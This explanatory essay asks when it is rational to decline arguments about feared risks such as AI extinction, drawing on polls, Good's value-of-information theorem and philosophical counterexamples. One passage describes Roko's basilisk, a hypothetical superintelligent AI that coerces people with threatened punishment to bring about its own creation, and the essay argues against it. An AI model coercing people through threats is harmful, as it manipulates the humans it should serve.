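# Declining to engage with detailed arguments for a feared risk: when it is rational, and how to seek the truth without panic

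## What does declining an argument mean?

To decline an argument is to choose not to hear, read or weigh it when it is available, either permanently or for a while. People do this every day, mostly without bad consequences. The choice gets harder when the argument concerns a great harm, because a person who declines may miss a true warning, but engaging may leave them believing a false one, or just frightened. Philosophers treat this as a problem of evidence and rational choice, while psychologists treat it as one of persuasion and anxiety. A current example is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

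Suppose a history teacher follows the news but has no training in computing. In September 2026 she hears that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, has resigned and written that neither is acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies says there is more than a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes both events. A friend lends her a long book that sets out the full case for expecting the worst, but she does not want to read it.

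### How many people share the worry

Her unease is common. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 said the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when Pew's yearly figure went from 38% to 52%, and it has hardly changed since.

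That question is about daily life, and the worries behind the answers are largely about work and personal data. In the same June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% in a separate Pew survey from February thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

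People give different reasons when nobody suggests any to them. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked respondents to explain their ratings in their own words. Those who saw high risks most often wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections. According to New Space Economy's summary (2025), 27% of that group gave this reason, 17% named loss of human control of AI, and 9% named jobs.

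Fear for human survival is now widespread, alongside an older and steadier worry about jobs and privacy, but its strength varies a great deal from person to person. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, though "could potentially" is a low bar. In a Politico poll from the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A columnist argues in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* that jobs are what people really worry about, but these polls make it hard to maintain that extinction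 hardly figures. Because the questions differ so much, we can't tell from the percentages which fear weighs more with any one person.

### Five ways to decline

The teacher can decline the book in several ways, and they leave her in quite different positions.

She can leave the book unopened. She still knows that it exists and that some informed people accept its conclusion, which is already a kind of evidence. But she doesn't know their reasons, so she can't tell whether those reasons are good.

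She can postpone reading the book until the summer holiday. If she does intend to read it then, she loses little by waiting, unless the book would have led her to do something useful before the summer. Postponing without a date is more doubtful, since she may never read it.

She can read a two-page summary, which gives her the conclusion and the outline but usually leaves out the intermediate steps and the qualifications. These omissions can make a careful argument look poorly supported, or hide the step where a bad one fails.

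She can let someone else judge the argument, such as a sister who works in software. She then declines to weigh it herself but still lets it influence her through her sister's verdict. Most people form most of their beliefs about medicine or engineering this way, and it works well when competent judges agree. If they disagree, she has to choose among them, which raises the question of how worried a non-expert should be about a claim that nobody can test in advance.

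A reader can also decline an argument while reading every page of it, if she has decided beforehand that nothing in it will change her mind. She may appear to have engaged with the argument, and may even be able to recite it, but she has not weighed it. An ordinary sceptic also starts out doubtful, but could name something that would change her mind.

### Three motives

People who decline in the same way may have different motives for it, and what would justify the refusal depends on the motive.

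The teacher may fear being misled. She knows that clever people have argued well for false things, and she suspects that she could not spot the flaw in an argument so far from her own field. Her doubt about her own judgement raises some of the oldest questions in the subject, including whether it can make sense to refuse free information and whether a person may dismiss an argument she cannot refute. Whether her fear is justified also depends on how persuasion works. A long, detailed story of disaster might make a risk seem more likely than it is, or readers might be harder to persuade than she supposes.

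A person may decline to read an argument because she is short of time. A long book takes ten or fifteen hours to read, and there are other books about other dangers. Nobody can read them all, so lack of time is sometimes reason enough to refuse. It is harder to say when, if ever, a warning is so serious that she has a duty to examine it.

Or she may fear that the argument will distress her. She expects to sleep badly, and perhaps to be no use to anyone for a week. The fear has some basis. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* reports that therapists are seeing more people who are anxious about AI. The questions here are whether avoiding frightening information helps the person who avoids it, which researchers study as information avoidance, and whether people can examine such information without panicking.

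A person may have several of these motives at once and not know which one is stopping her, partly because lack of time is easier to admit than fear. One way to find out is to imagine changing a single condition and ask whether she would still refuse. If the teacher would still refuse a version that took ten minutes, time was not the obstacle. If she would happily read an equally long and technical book with a cheerful conclusion, she cannot be worried only about missing errors, because that book could mislead her just as easily.

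### Credence, evidence and choice

Much of the argument about declining uses a small vocabulary from probability theory and decision theory. A medical test is enough to introduce it.

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose that one in a hundred people of the teacher's age has a certain illness, and that she knows nothing else that bears on her own case. Her credence that she has it should be 0.01. This is her prior, the credence she holds before the evidence comes in. She then takes a test. It comes out positive for 90% of people who have the illness, and also, wrongly, for 5% of people who do not. Among 10,000 people like her, the results would on average look like this:

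| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Her result is positive. She now belongs among the 585 people in the first column, of whom 90 are ill, so her new credence should be 90/585, or about 0.15. This is her posterior. The rule she has followed is conditionalization: the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in it conditional on what one has learned. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, it reads

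P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(E | H) × P_old(H) / P_old(E).

Many people expect a figure much higher than 15%. It is low because healthy people outnumber sick people by so much that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, whatever the prior odds. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. The teacher's odds of being ill were 1 to 99, so they become 18 to 99, again about 15%. A patient whose symptoms already gave her even odds would move to 18 to 1, or about 95%, after the same result. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change anyone's odds, however striking it may feel.

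To decide what to do, she also needs the expected utility of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose untreated illness would reduce her well-being by 100 units, and a treatment always cures it but has side effects that reduce her well-being by 10 units whether or not she is ill. Treatment then has an expected utility of −10. Doing nothing has an expected utility of −100 times her credence that she is ill, which is −1 before the test and about −15 after the positive result. So she should do nothing before the test but take the treatment after the positive result, even though she is still probably healthy. A bad enough outcome can justify action at a credence well below one half, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still have reason to attend to it.

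Suppose now that she reads the book and finds it convincing. The fact that it convinced her is itself evidence, and its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she would be to find such a book convincing if the danger were real than if it were not. Nobody has measured her error rates as a judge of arguments about extinction, the way clinical trials can measure those of a medical test. If a skilled author could have persuaded her whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is close to 1 and being persuaded should change her belief very little. A reader who decides in advance not to change her mind is in effect setting the ratio at 1 before opening the book, and she needs some reason to think that number is right.

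### Reading without end

Someone can also read a lot about a frightening claim without becoming better able to judge it. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, posted around August 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, describes one such case. Its author, a content writer with the username bethhw, had tried ChatGPT and feared that it might replace her. Her employer promised to keep using human writers "for now". She decided to find out as much as she could about AI. She first came across the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and then a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. Her question soon changed from whether AI would take her job to whether it would kill her.

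She then looked for a moderate expert consensus for a month and did not find one. By the time she wrote, she was using every free second to collect strangers' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and of "p(doom)", slang for how likely someone thinks it is that AI will end in catastrophe. Some said three years, some said ten, and some said there was nothing to worry about. She compared it to having "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors" and wrote that she had no idea what to believe. She also found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked, and she could not talk to her family and friends, who thought the whole thing ridiculous.

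Part of the trouble was that she was collecting other people's probability estimates without the evidence behind them. She admitted that she skimmed a lot because the technical and philosophical details were beyond her. She recalled a survey in which about half of machine-learning researchers gave extinction from AI a chance above 10%, and added that the median answer was around 5%. If half of a group's answers to one question are above 10%, the median cannot be 5%. The figures may come from differently worded questions, but she couldn't tell from the numbers alone. She had also read of a forecasting contest in which experts gave single-digit percentages and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave figures below 1%.

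More estimates of the same kind would not have helped much. One person who replied to her had read these debates for years and said the pessimists "don't know anything I don't" and mostly find different arguments persuasive. If so, a thirtieth estimate adds little to the first few, because it is another reaction to the same material.

Two other commenters disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. One said that the probability of extinction by supervolcano is a frequency, known from past eruptions, whereas a probability of extinction by AI only describes the state of our knowledge. The other replied that the two differ only in degree, because there is no record of volcanoes wiping out human civilizations either, and almost every such figure depends on a model. The second argument is stronger. Both numbers are credences, and the volcano figure is steadier because the geological record supports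 more of the steps behind it.

The same fear can produce both the content writer's searching and the history teacher's decision not to read the book. The writer described herself as prone to existential anxiety and to fixation on certain topics. During her month of searching, she scanned articles for a sentence saying that a minority of researchers expect the worst but most do not, so that she could stop. The teacher, if distress is her motive, gets relief by not reading. Neither has weighed the argument, and by that measure the writer was declining it too, despite her hours of podcasts and forum threads. In a later comment that appears to be hers, she thanks the people who replied and says their answers helped her think the issue through a bit more.

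## Can free information be worth refusing?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that someone who maximizes expected utility can never expect to do worse by accepting free information before she decides. She can expect to do better, unless one act would be best whatever she learned. A person who fears being misled may say she expects to choose worse after reading an argument, but Good's proof seems to rule this out.

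Information is free in the sense Good's theorem requires only if getting it takes no money or time, means giving up no other opportunity, and the information itself causes no distress. A book that takes fifteen hours to read is not free, so the theorem doesn't imply that the history teacher should read it. But the theorem does challenge her refusal if a friend offers to explain the argument over a lunch they were going to have anyway, and she declines because the argument might mislead her.

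### Good's theorem

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, the philosopher Neth illustrates the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B race tomorrow, and a bettor thinks each equally likely to win. She can bet on A, bet on B or not bet at all. A winning bet earns $1 and a losing bet costs $2. Either bet has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so she should not bet, which has an expected payoff of 0.

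Now suppose she can first hear an accurate weather forecast for free. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If the forecast is rain, she bets on A and expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼. If it is sunshine, she bets on B and expects the same. Listening therefore raises her expected payoff from 0 to ¼. She will still lose one time in four, and on those days she would have done better not to listen, but Good's claim is only about what she can expect when she decides whether to listen.

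The proof takes a few lines. Let E stand for any of the things she might learn, with probability p(E), and let EU(a | E) be the expected utility of an act a given E. Let a* be the act that looks best to her now. Then

EU(a*) = Σ p(E) × EU(a* | E) ≤ Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E),

where each sum runs over everything she might learn and each maximum over the acts open to her. The left-hand side is the value of choosing now. It equals the middle expression because an act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities across the things she might learn. The right-hand side is the value of learning first and then choosing. It cannot be smaller, because for every E the best act given E is at least as good as a*. The gap between the two is the value of information.

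Ahmed and Salow draw a comparison with taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A government that sets taxes state by state can always use the best national scheme everywhere, and it can switch to a different scheme in any state where that would work better.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Learning costs nothing, and it leaves the available acts and the value of their outcomes as they were.
- The agent maximizes expected utility, both now and after learning.
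- Her credences are precise, with a single number for each claim.
- She is certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns.
- The things she might learn exclude one another, and she will learn exactly which of them is true.
- Her decision to learn does not alter the events on which her payoff depends.

Philosophers have found cases where one of these assumptions fails and free information looks worth refusing. Such a case can support the conclusion that ignorance is sometimes reasonable, or the opposite conclusion that any theory of choice that recommends ignorance must be wrong.

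### Strong dislike of risk

Many people prefer safety more than expected utility theory allows. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a version of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. A fair lottery has 100 tickets, and a player who holds one of them, without knowing its number, chooses how it will pay:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
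|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Tickets 2–11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Tickets 12–100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe. They also prefer L4 to L3, where neither option is safe. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, however she values money. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On tickets 1–11, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 the same as L4, so the two choices are identical there.

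The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits both preferences. It scores an option by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the probability, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. L1 then scores 1,000. L2 pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $2,000 with probability 0.10, so it scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, slightly less than L1.

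Now someone offers to tell the player, before she chooses between L1 and L2, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. If it is, L2 scores (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, against 1,000 for L1, so she will switch to L2. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing L2, which she currently ranks below L1, so by her own standards she should refuse.

Several critics count this against the theory. As Neth reports, Peter Wakker concluded in 1988 that such preferences are irrational because they lead people to reject free information, and Buchak herself considers this a serious drawback. As a partial defence, she has suggested that refusing might serve a person's practical aims and still be a failing in them as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this defence. They argue that if the attitude to risk in Buchak's theory is rational, it should also govern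 how people pursue accurate beliefs, and they show that it then sometimes favours avoiding evidence for the sake of accuracy itself. They leave open whether this excuses ignorance or discredits the attitude to risk.

### Credences without a single number

Few people can honestly put one number on the chance of a catastrophe, so some philosophers represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show how free information can cause trouble for such a person.

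Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but a bettor has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects one urn, and a marble is drawn from it at random. She can take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Her credence in black is exactly one half, because all twenty marbles are equally likely to be drawn and ten are black. The bet has an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so she should take it.

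Then someone offers to tell her which urn the coin selected. Suppose she learns it is X. She doesn't know how many black marbles X holds, so her credence in black now spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. The same happens if it is Y. This widening is called dilation. If she always picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, she will now decline the bet and get nothing. She can foresee this, so beforehand she would pay any amount below 1 not to hear which urn it is.

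In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern conclude from such cases that people whose uncertainty takes this form are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that this aversion to information counts against the theories that allow it. Bradley and Steele keep imprecise credences and attribute the problem to the cautious rule. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some other option does better on every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always permits accepting free information, though it may also permit refusing it, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better.

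At most, this permits the teacher to refuse, and the urn example doesn't fit her case very well. The bettor started with a precise credence and lost that precision by learning. The teacher probably has only a vague idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is, so she has less precision to lose.

### Evidence that one misjudges

Ahmed and Salow describe a viewer who responds correctly to her evidence and still does worse by looking. She glances at an unmarked clock with a single hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. She can place the hand only to within one step, so if it points at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

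She can buy two bets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Suppose she looks when the hand is at 53. She can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even, so her credence in "even" rises to 2/3. She buys that bet and loses her 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the bet on odd and also loses. She knows beforehand that looking will lead her to buy a losing bet, so she should not look.

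She can't foresee the trap and bet the other way, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53.

One objection is that a glance would make the middle position seem most likely. If her credence were 0.8 in the middle position and 0.1 in each neighbour, looking would help her. Ahmed and Salow agree, but reply that the problem returns, at suitable prices, whenever her credence in each neighbour is more than 1/4. Other philosophers deny that a person's evidence can be hidden from her in this way. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle that dispute, but conclude that looking before you leap isn't obviously good advice, even when looking is free.

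They instead defend the weaker principle that a rational person makes her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She need not learn the answer herself. For example, she could program a computer to place her bet based on a fact that only the computer can detect. The teacher could similarly ask her sister to read the book and tell her only whether there is anything she should do.

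The clock example is only a limited excuse for not reading. The viewer loses because her evidence misleads her every time. An argument would be like the clock only if it tended to convince the teacher when its conclusion was false and leave her doubtful when it was true. This is a much stronger claim than saying that arguments sometimes mislead.

### Ann and the risk of overreacting

The teacher's worry is closer to the one Neth defends. Neth keeps expected utility and precise credences, and drops only the assumption that a person is certain she will conditionalize on what she learns.

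He thinks nobody should be certain that they will conditionalize. How someone's beliefs will change is an empirical matter, and a stroke or a drug could interfere. Psychologists have also documented common errors, such as neglecting how rare an illness is when a test comes back positive, and anyone who knows this research has reason to think that she might make them too. If she gave no credence to that possibility, no later evidence could persuade her of it, so long as she conditionalized. Her doubt can be reasonable even if she intends to conditionalize and always does.

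In Neth's simplest example, a woman named Ann can bet on the second of two fair coin tosses. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she should not bet. She can see the first toss before deciding, although it has no bearing on the second. But she thinks that if she looks, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become confident, for example, that tails is due after heads. She would then make a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look.

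There the information was useless, so refusing it cost nothing. Neth then changes the example so that Ann could learn something valuable. The coin now has an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is 2/3, and likewise for tails. She can bet on either side or stay out:

| Bet on the second toss | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | $0 | $0 |
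| Slightly risky | +$1 | −$1 |
| Very risky | +$2 | −$10 |

If she doesn't look, her best expected payoff is 0. If she looks, sees heads and conditionalizes, she makes the slightly risky bet on heads, which has an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The very risky bet would be a mistake, because its expected payoff is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2.

But with probability ε she overreacts and becomes far too confident of heads. Neth sets her confidence at 0.9, where the two bets on heads happen to tie at 0.8, so suppose that it goes up to 0.95. The slightly risky bet now seems to her to be worth 0.90 and the very risky bet 1.40. She takes the very risky bet, which by her earlier and better judgement is worth −2. The same holds if she sees tails. The expected value of looking is

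(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. Above that figure she should refuse to look, although looking is free and relevant to her choice.

Neth also proves that if someone has any doubt, however small, that she will conditionalize, there is some set of options for which she should refuse free information. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is really best, and that outcomes can take a wide enough range of values. Under the first assumption, he also shows that doubts about one's own reasoning never make information more valuable. But he doesn't conclude that refusing is generally wise. If Ann's chance of overreacting is one in ten, looking is still worth 0.1.

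Neth thinks his result excuses some ignorance. He also thinks it weakens the case against Buchak's theory, since expected utility theory can recommend refusing free information too. One of his everyday examples is a patient who sees a blood marker rise within the normal range and wants further tests she doesn't need. Another is a person who stops talking to a manipulator who says only true things, because she doubts she would respond sensibly.

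The teacher can use this defence only if she expects to overreact in a way that leads her to do something harmful, such as quitting her job on impulse. A tendency to shrug off warnings is no reason to refuse, because if Ann ignored the first toss and made no bet, she would get 0, the same as if she hadn't looked. The teacher also needs some evidence that she is likely to overreact, as Ann has from friends like her who all made the same mistake. Without such evidence, she may have chosen a high ε because she doesn't want to read the book.

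### Removing options before learning

Instead of refusing to look at the first toss, Ann could protect herself by having the bookmaker withdraw both very risky bets before she looks. This variation uses Neth's numbers but is not his. If she then sees heads and overreacts, she will think the slightly risky bet on heads is the best option left, and she would make the same bet if she conditionalized. Looking is now worth 1/3 whatever ε is.

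| Chance of overreacting (ε) | Don't look | Look, all bets open | Look, very risky bets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.83 | 0.33 |

When Ann should refuse to look while every bet is open to her, she can do even better by ruling out some of the bets and then looking. If the teacher fears that the book would make her resign or empty her savings account, she might do better to make it temporarily impossible for herself to do either, and then read it.

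Looking is worth the full 1/3 only if Ann overreacts in the right direction. Suppose that with probability g she instead commits the gambler's fallacy and makes the slightly risky bet on the wrong side, which is worth −1/3. Looking is then worth (1 − 2g)/3, which is less than 1/3 but still positive if g is below one half.

Ann lost nothing by giving up the very risky bets, because they were never justified. But a warning of catastrophe might justify drastic action, and the more likely drastic action is to turn out to be right, the worse it is to rule it out beforehand. Suppose that with probability q Ann will see proof that the coin always lands the same way. The very risky bet on that side would then be worth 2, and the slightly risky bet only 1. By giving up the very risky bets, she loses 1 with probability q and avoids an average loss of (7/3)ε with probability 1 − q. If ε is 0.10, she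 should keep them when q is above about 19%.

A bookmaker can withdraw a bet, but nobody can take away the teacher's option to resign. She might require her sister's signature for any withdrawal from her savings. A waiting period after reading gives similar but weaker protection. Otherwise she has to rely on her resolve.

Ye shows in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that if a person is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand, she can never expect to lose by getting free evidence, even if she is unsure how her beliefs will change. She can still follow any plan that she could have followed without the evidence, and she can also make new plans that depend on what she learns. This covers the clock and Buchak's theory as well. The viewer, for example, could resolve to buy neither bet, whatever she sees.

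Certainty is hard to achieve, though, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should follow an earlier plan that she now thinks is mistaken. If the book convinces the teacher that she ought to resign, her promise to stay will look like a mistake she made before reading it. If she really can't resign, she doesn't have to decide while she is alarmed whether to keep the promise.

Limiting what she may do doesn't prevent harms that don't depend on her later actions, such as her lying awake or someone else treating her differently because of what she knows.

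### When knowing changes what happens

In the cases so far, learning did not change the world, but sometimes it does. For example, looking up the murderer's name before reading a crime novel spoils the book. Bradley and Steele reply that this is not an exception to Good's theorem, because reading a mystery when one knows the answer is a different and less enjoyable act, so the information was not free.

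*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case that is harder to explain away. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no reason to prefer either, and she has put $1 in that box. An onlooker who saw her do it offers you a free note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you choose as the psychologist predicted and get the dollar. Reading it lowers your expected payoff to 90 cents, because you then follow the note instead of choosing as you would have without it.

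Threats can also depend on what the target knows. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat has to reach its target to change what the target does. A blackmailer gains nothing by writing to someone who never opens letters. But the habit protects the target only if the blackmailer knows about it. If he doesn't, he may write anyway and carry out the threat when no money comes, and the target will have lost the chance to pay or call the police.

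Staying ignorant might protect the teacher from a blackmailer's threat, but it can't protect her from the danger her book warns about. That danger is equally great whether or not she reads the book, just as reading about an earthquake doesn't make one more likely.

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "information hazard" as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The term covers much more than threats, including, for example, instructions for making a dangerous virus. Sometimes the person at risk is the one who knows, such as a witness whom a criminal wants to silence. But most of these hazards are reasons not to share information, and only a few are reasons not to hear it. Good's theorem doesn't settle what to tell other people because, as Neth notes, Good himself showed in 1974 that his argument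 fails when one person decides whether another should learn something.

Roko's basilisk, named after the mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it, is an argument that combines a threat with dangerous knowledge. A user called Roko posted it in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to motivate people to help now. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, since the threat could not have influenced them. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped to make it famous. He later said that he had never thought the argument worked, but had objected to Roko publishing an idea that Roko believed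 to be dangerous.

Most people who have examined the argument reject it. Once such an AI existed, punishing people would use up resources and could not change whether it had been built. Defenders reply that the AI might have a policy of punishing because people in the past could predict that policy. But nobody today can predict a particular future AI's policies in that much detail, and if people ignore such threats, the AI gains nothing from a policy of making them. There is also no reason to single out this AI from others one could imagine, including one that punishes the people who did help. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God for fear of missing an infinite reward, make the same point about rival gods. A reader who accepts any of these objections has nothing to fear from having heard the argument.

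## Can you dismiss an argument you cannot refute?

Roko's basilisk is easy to dismiss because its flaws are easy to state. Outsiders usually find arguments about distant dangers harder to fault. The history teacher might read her friend's book, find every step plausible, and still feel that the conclusion can't be right. Some writers think she can admit that she can't find a mistake and still reasonably remain unconvinced.

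### Velikovsky and his rivals

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, defends remaining unconvinced by an argument you cannot refute. When Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky. Historians reject Velikovsky's theories about the ancient world, but the book seemed so obviously correct to Alexander that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times.

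Reading other fringe authors got him out of this. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but no two could both be true, so he had found at least three false theories convincing. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and, not wanting to spend thirty years studying it, decided to accept what archaeology professors believe.

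Alexander named his policy after learned helplessness, the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failures. If someone insists on telling him a revolutionary theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, so he should keep his prior belief.

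He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He thinks that less educated people need to apply it more widely, because almost any politician or swindler could out-argue them. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, since by one estimate 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors can wait for repeated trials and for the institutions that review them, but nobody can test a catastrophe that way.

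A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory eugenic sterilization. The legal and scientific arguments for it were very convincing at the time. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler might have been guided by his Catholic faith or just been lucky, and considered him wrong about everything else. Butler's stubbornness led him to the right answer in that case, but it was not a reliable method.

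Alexander concedes that his policy has a drawback. People who lack this defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. The teacher's refusal still does little harm as long as other people are examining the argument.

### What being convinced is worth

Alexander's Bayesian claim is exactly right only if true and false arguments are equally convincing. Suppose the teacher's prior for a frightening claim is 5%, and a book arguing for it would convince her 90% of the time if the claim were true. Her belief after reading the book should depend on how often such a book would also convince her if the claim were false.

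Suppose 500 of 10,000 such claims are true, and books arguing for those 500 convince her of 450. If she is also convinced of 80% of the 9,500 false claims, that adds 7,600, so only 450 of the 8,050 claims she is convinced of are true, or about 5.6%. If she is convinced of just 9% of the false claims, that adds 855, so 450 of 1,305 are true, or about 34%.

| Chance of convincing her if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Credence if convinced | Credence if unconvinced |
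|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 9% | 10 | 34% | 0.6% |

In the first row, Alexander's policy is exactly right. In the second, she loses little accuracy by ignoring that she is convinced, but she should still lower her confidence if the book fails to convince her. That would happen with 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so it halves her odds that the claim is true. In the last row, the policy would be a serious mistake.

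Whether these differences matter also depends on what she can do. Suppose, as in the medical example, that she would lose 100 units in the catastrophe and 10 by taking a precaution that fully protects her. She should take the precaution only if her credence is above 10%. With the 80% error rate, she should not take it whether or not the book convinces her, so reading is worth nothing as a guide to action. With the 9% error rate, she should take it if the book convinces her, and reading is worth about 3.2 units on average, before she counts the hours it takes.

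She has no record of her error rate, but Alexander's experience suggests a rough test. She could read two capable authors who reach opposite conclusions about AI. If both convince her, at least one has misled her, and she should trust her reactions in this field less. One pair of books is a small sample, but experiments on persuasion can help show how easily weak arguments persuade ordinary readers.

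She will also misjudge some parts of a book more often than others. A history teacher may not notice a mistake about how programmers train an AI system, but she can probably notice a false comparison with the Industrial Revolution. If the author is careless in the parts she can check, she has some reason to doubt the rest.

### Expecting to be persuaded

People sometimes refuse a book because they are sure that it would persuade them. This is a strange reason, because a person's possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average out to her present credence. Let H stand for the claim and C for her being convinced. Then

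P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C).

In the table's second row, the teacher has an 80.5% chance of being convinced. Her expected posterior is 0.805 × 5.6% + 0.195 × 2.6%, which equals her prior of 5% apart from rounding. A sound reader can't expect evidence to raise her credence on average, because any chance of a rise must be balanced by a chance of a fall.

Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and she is certain that reading the book would raise her estimate to 60%. If she thinks 60% would be the right estimate after reading the book, whatever it contains, she should raise her estimate to 60% now. If she thinks the book would persuade her whether or not the danger is real, she should keep her estimate at 5%.

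The same rule limits what she can expect when she is less certain. If her credence is 5%, she can give at most a 10% chance to sound reasoning raising it to 50% or more, because a 10% chance of 50% already contributes the full 5% to the average. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching 50% or more, either her credence should already be at least 40%, or she expects to overreact, as Ann might in Neth's example.

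The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a related rule, the principle of reflection, under which people should defer to what they will believe later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains that the principle needs exceptions for times when people expect to forget things or judge badly. Someone who takes only a little cash to a bar has made such an exception. The teacher could make one too if she has reason to think fear would impair her judgement.

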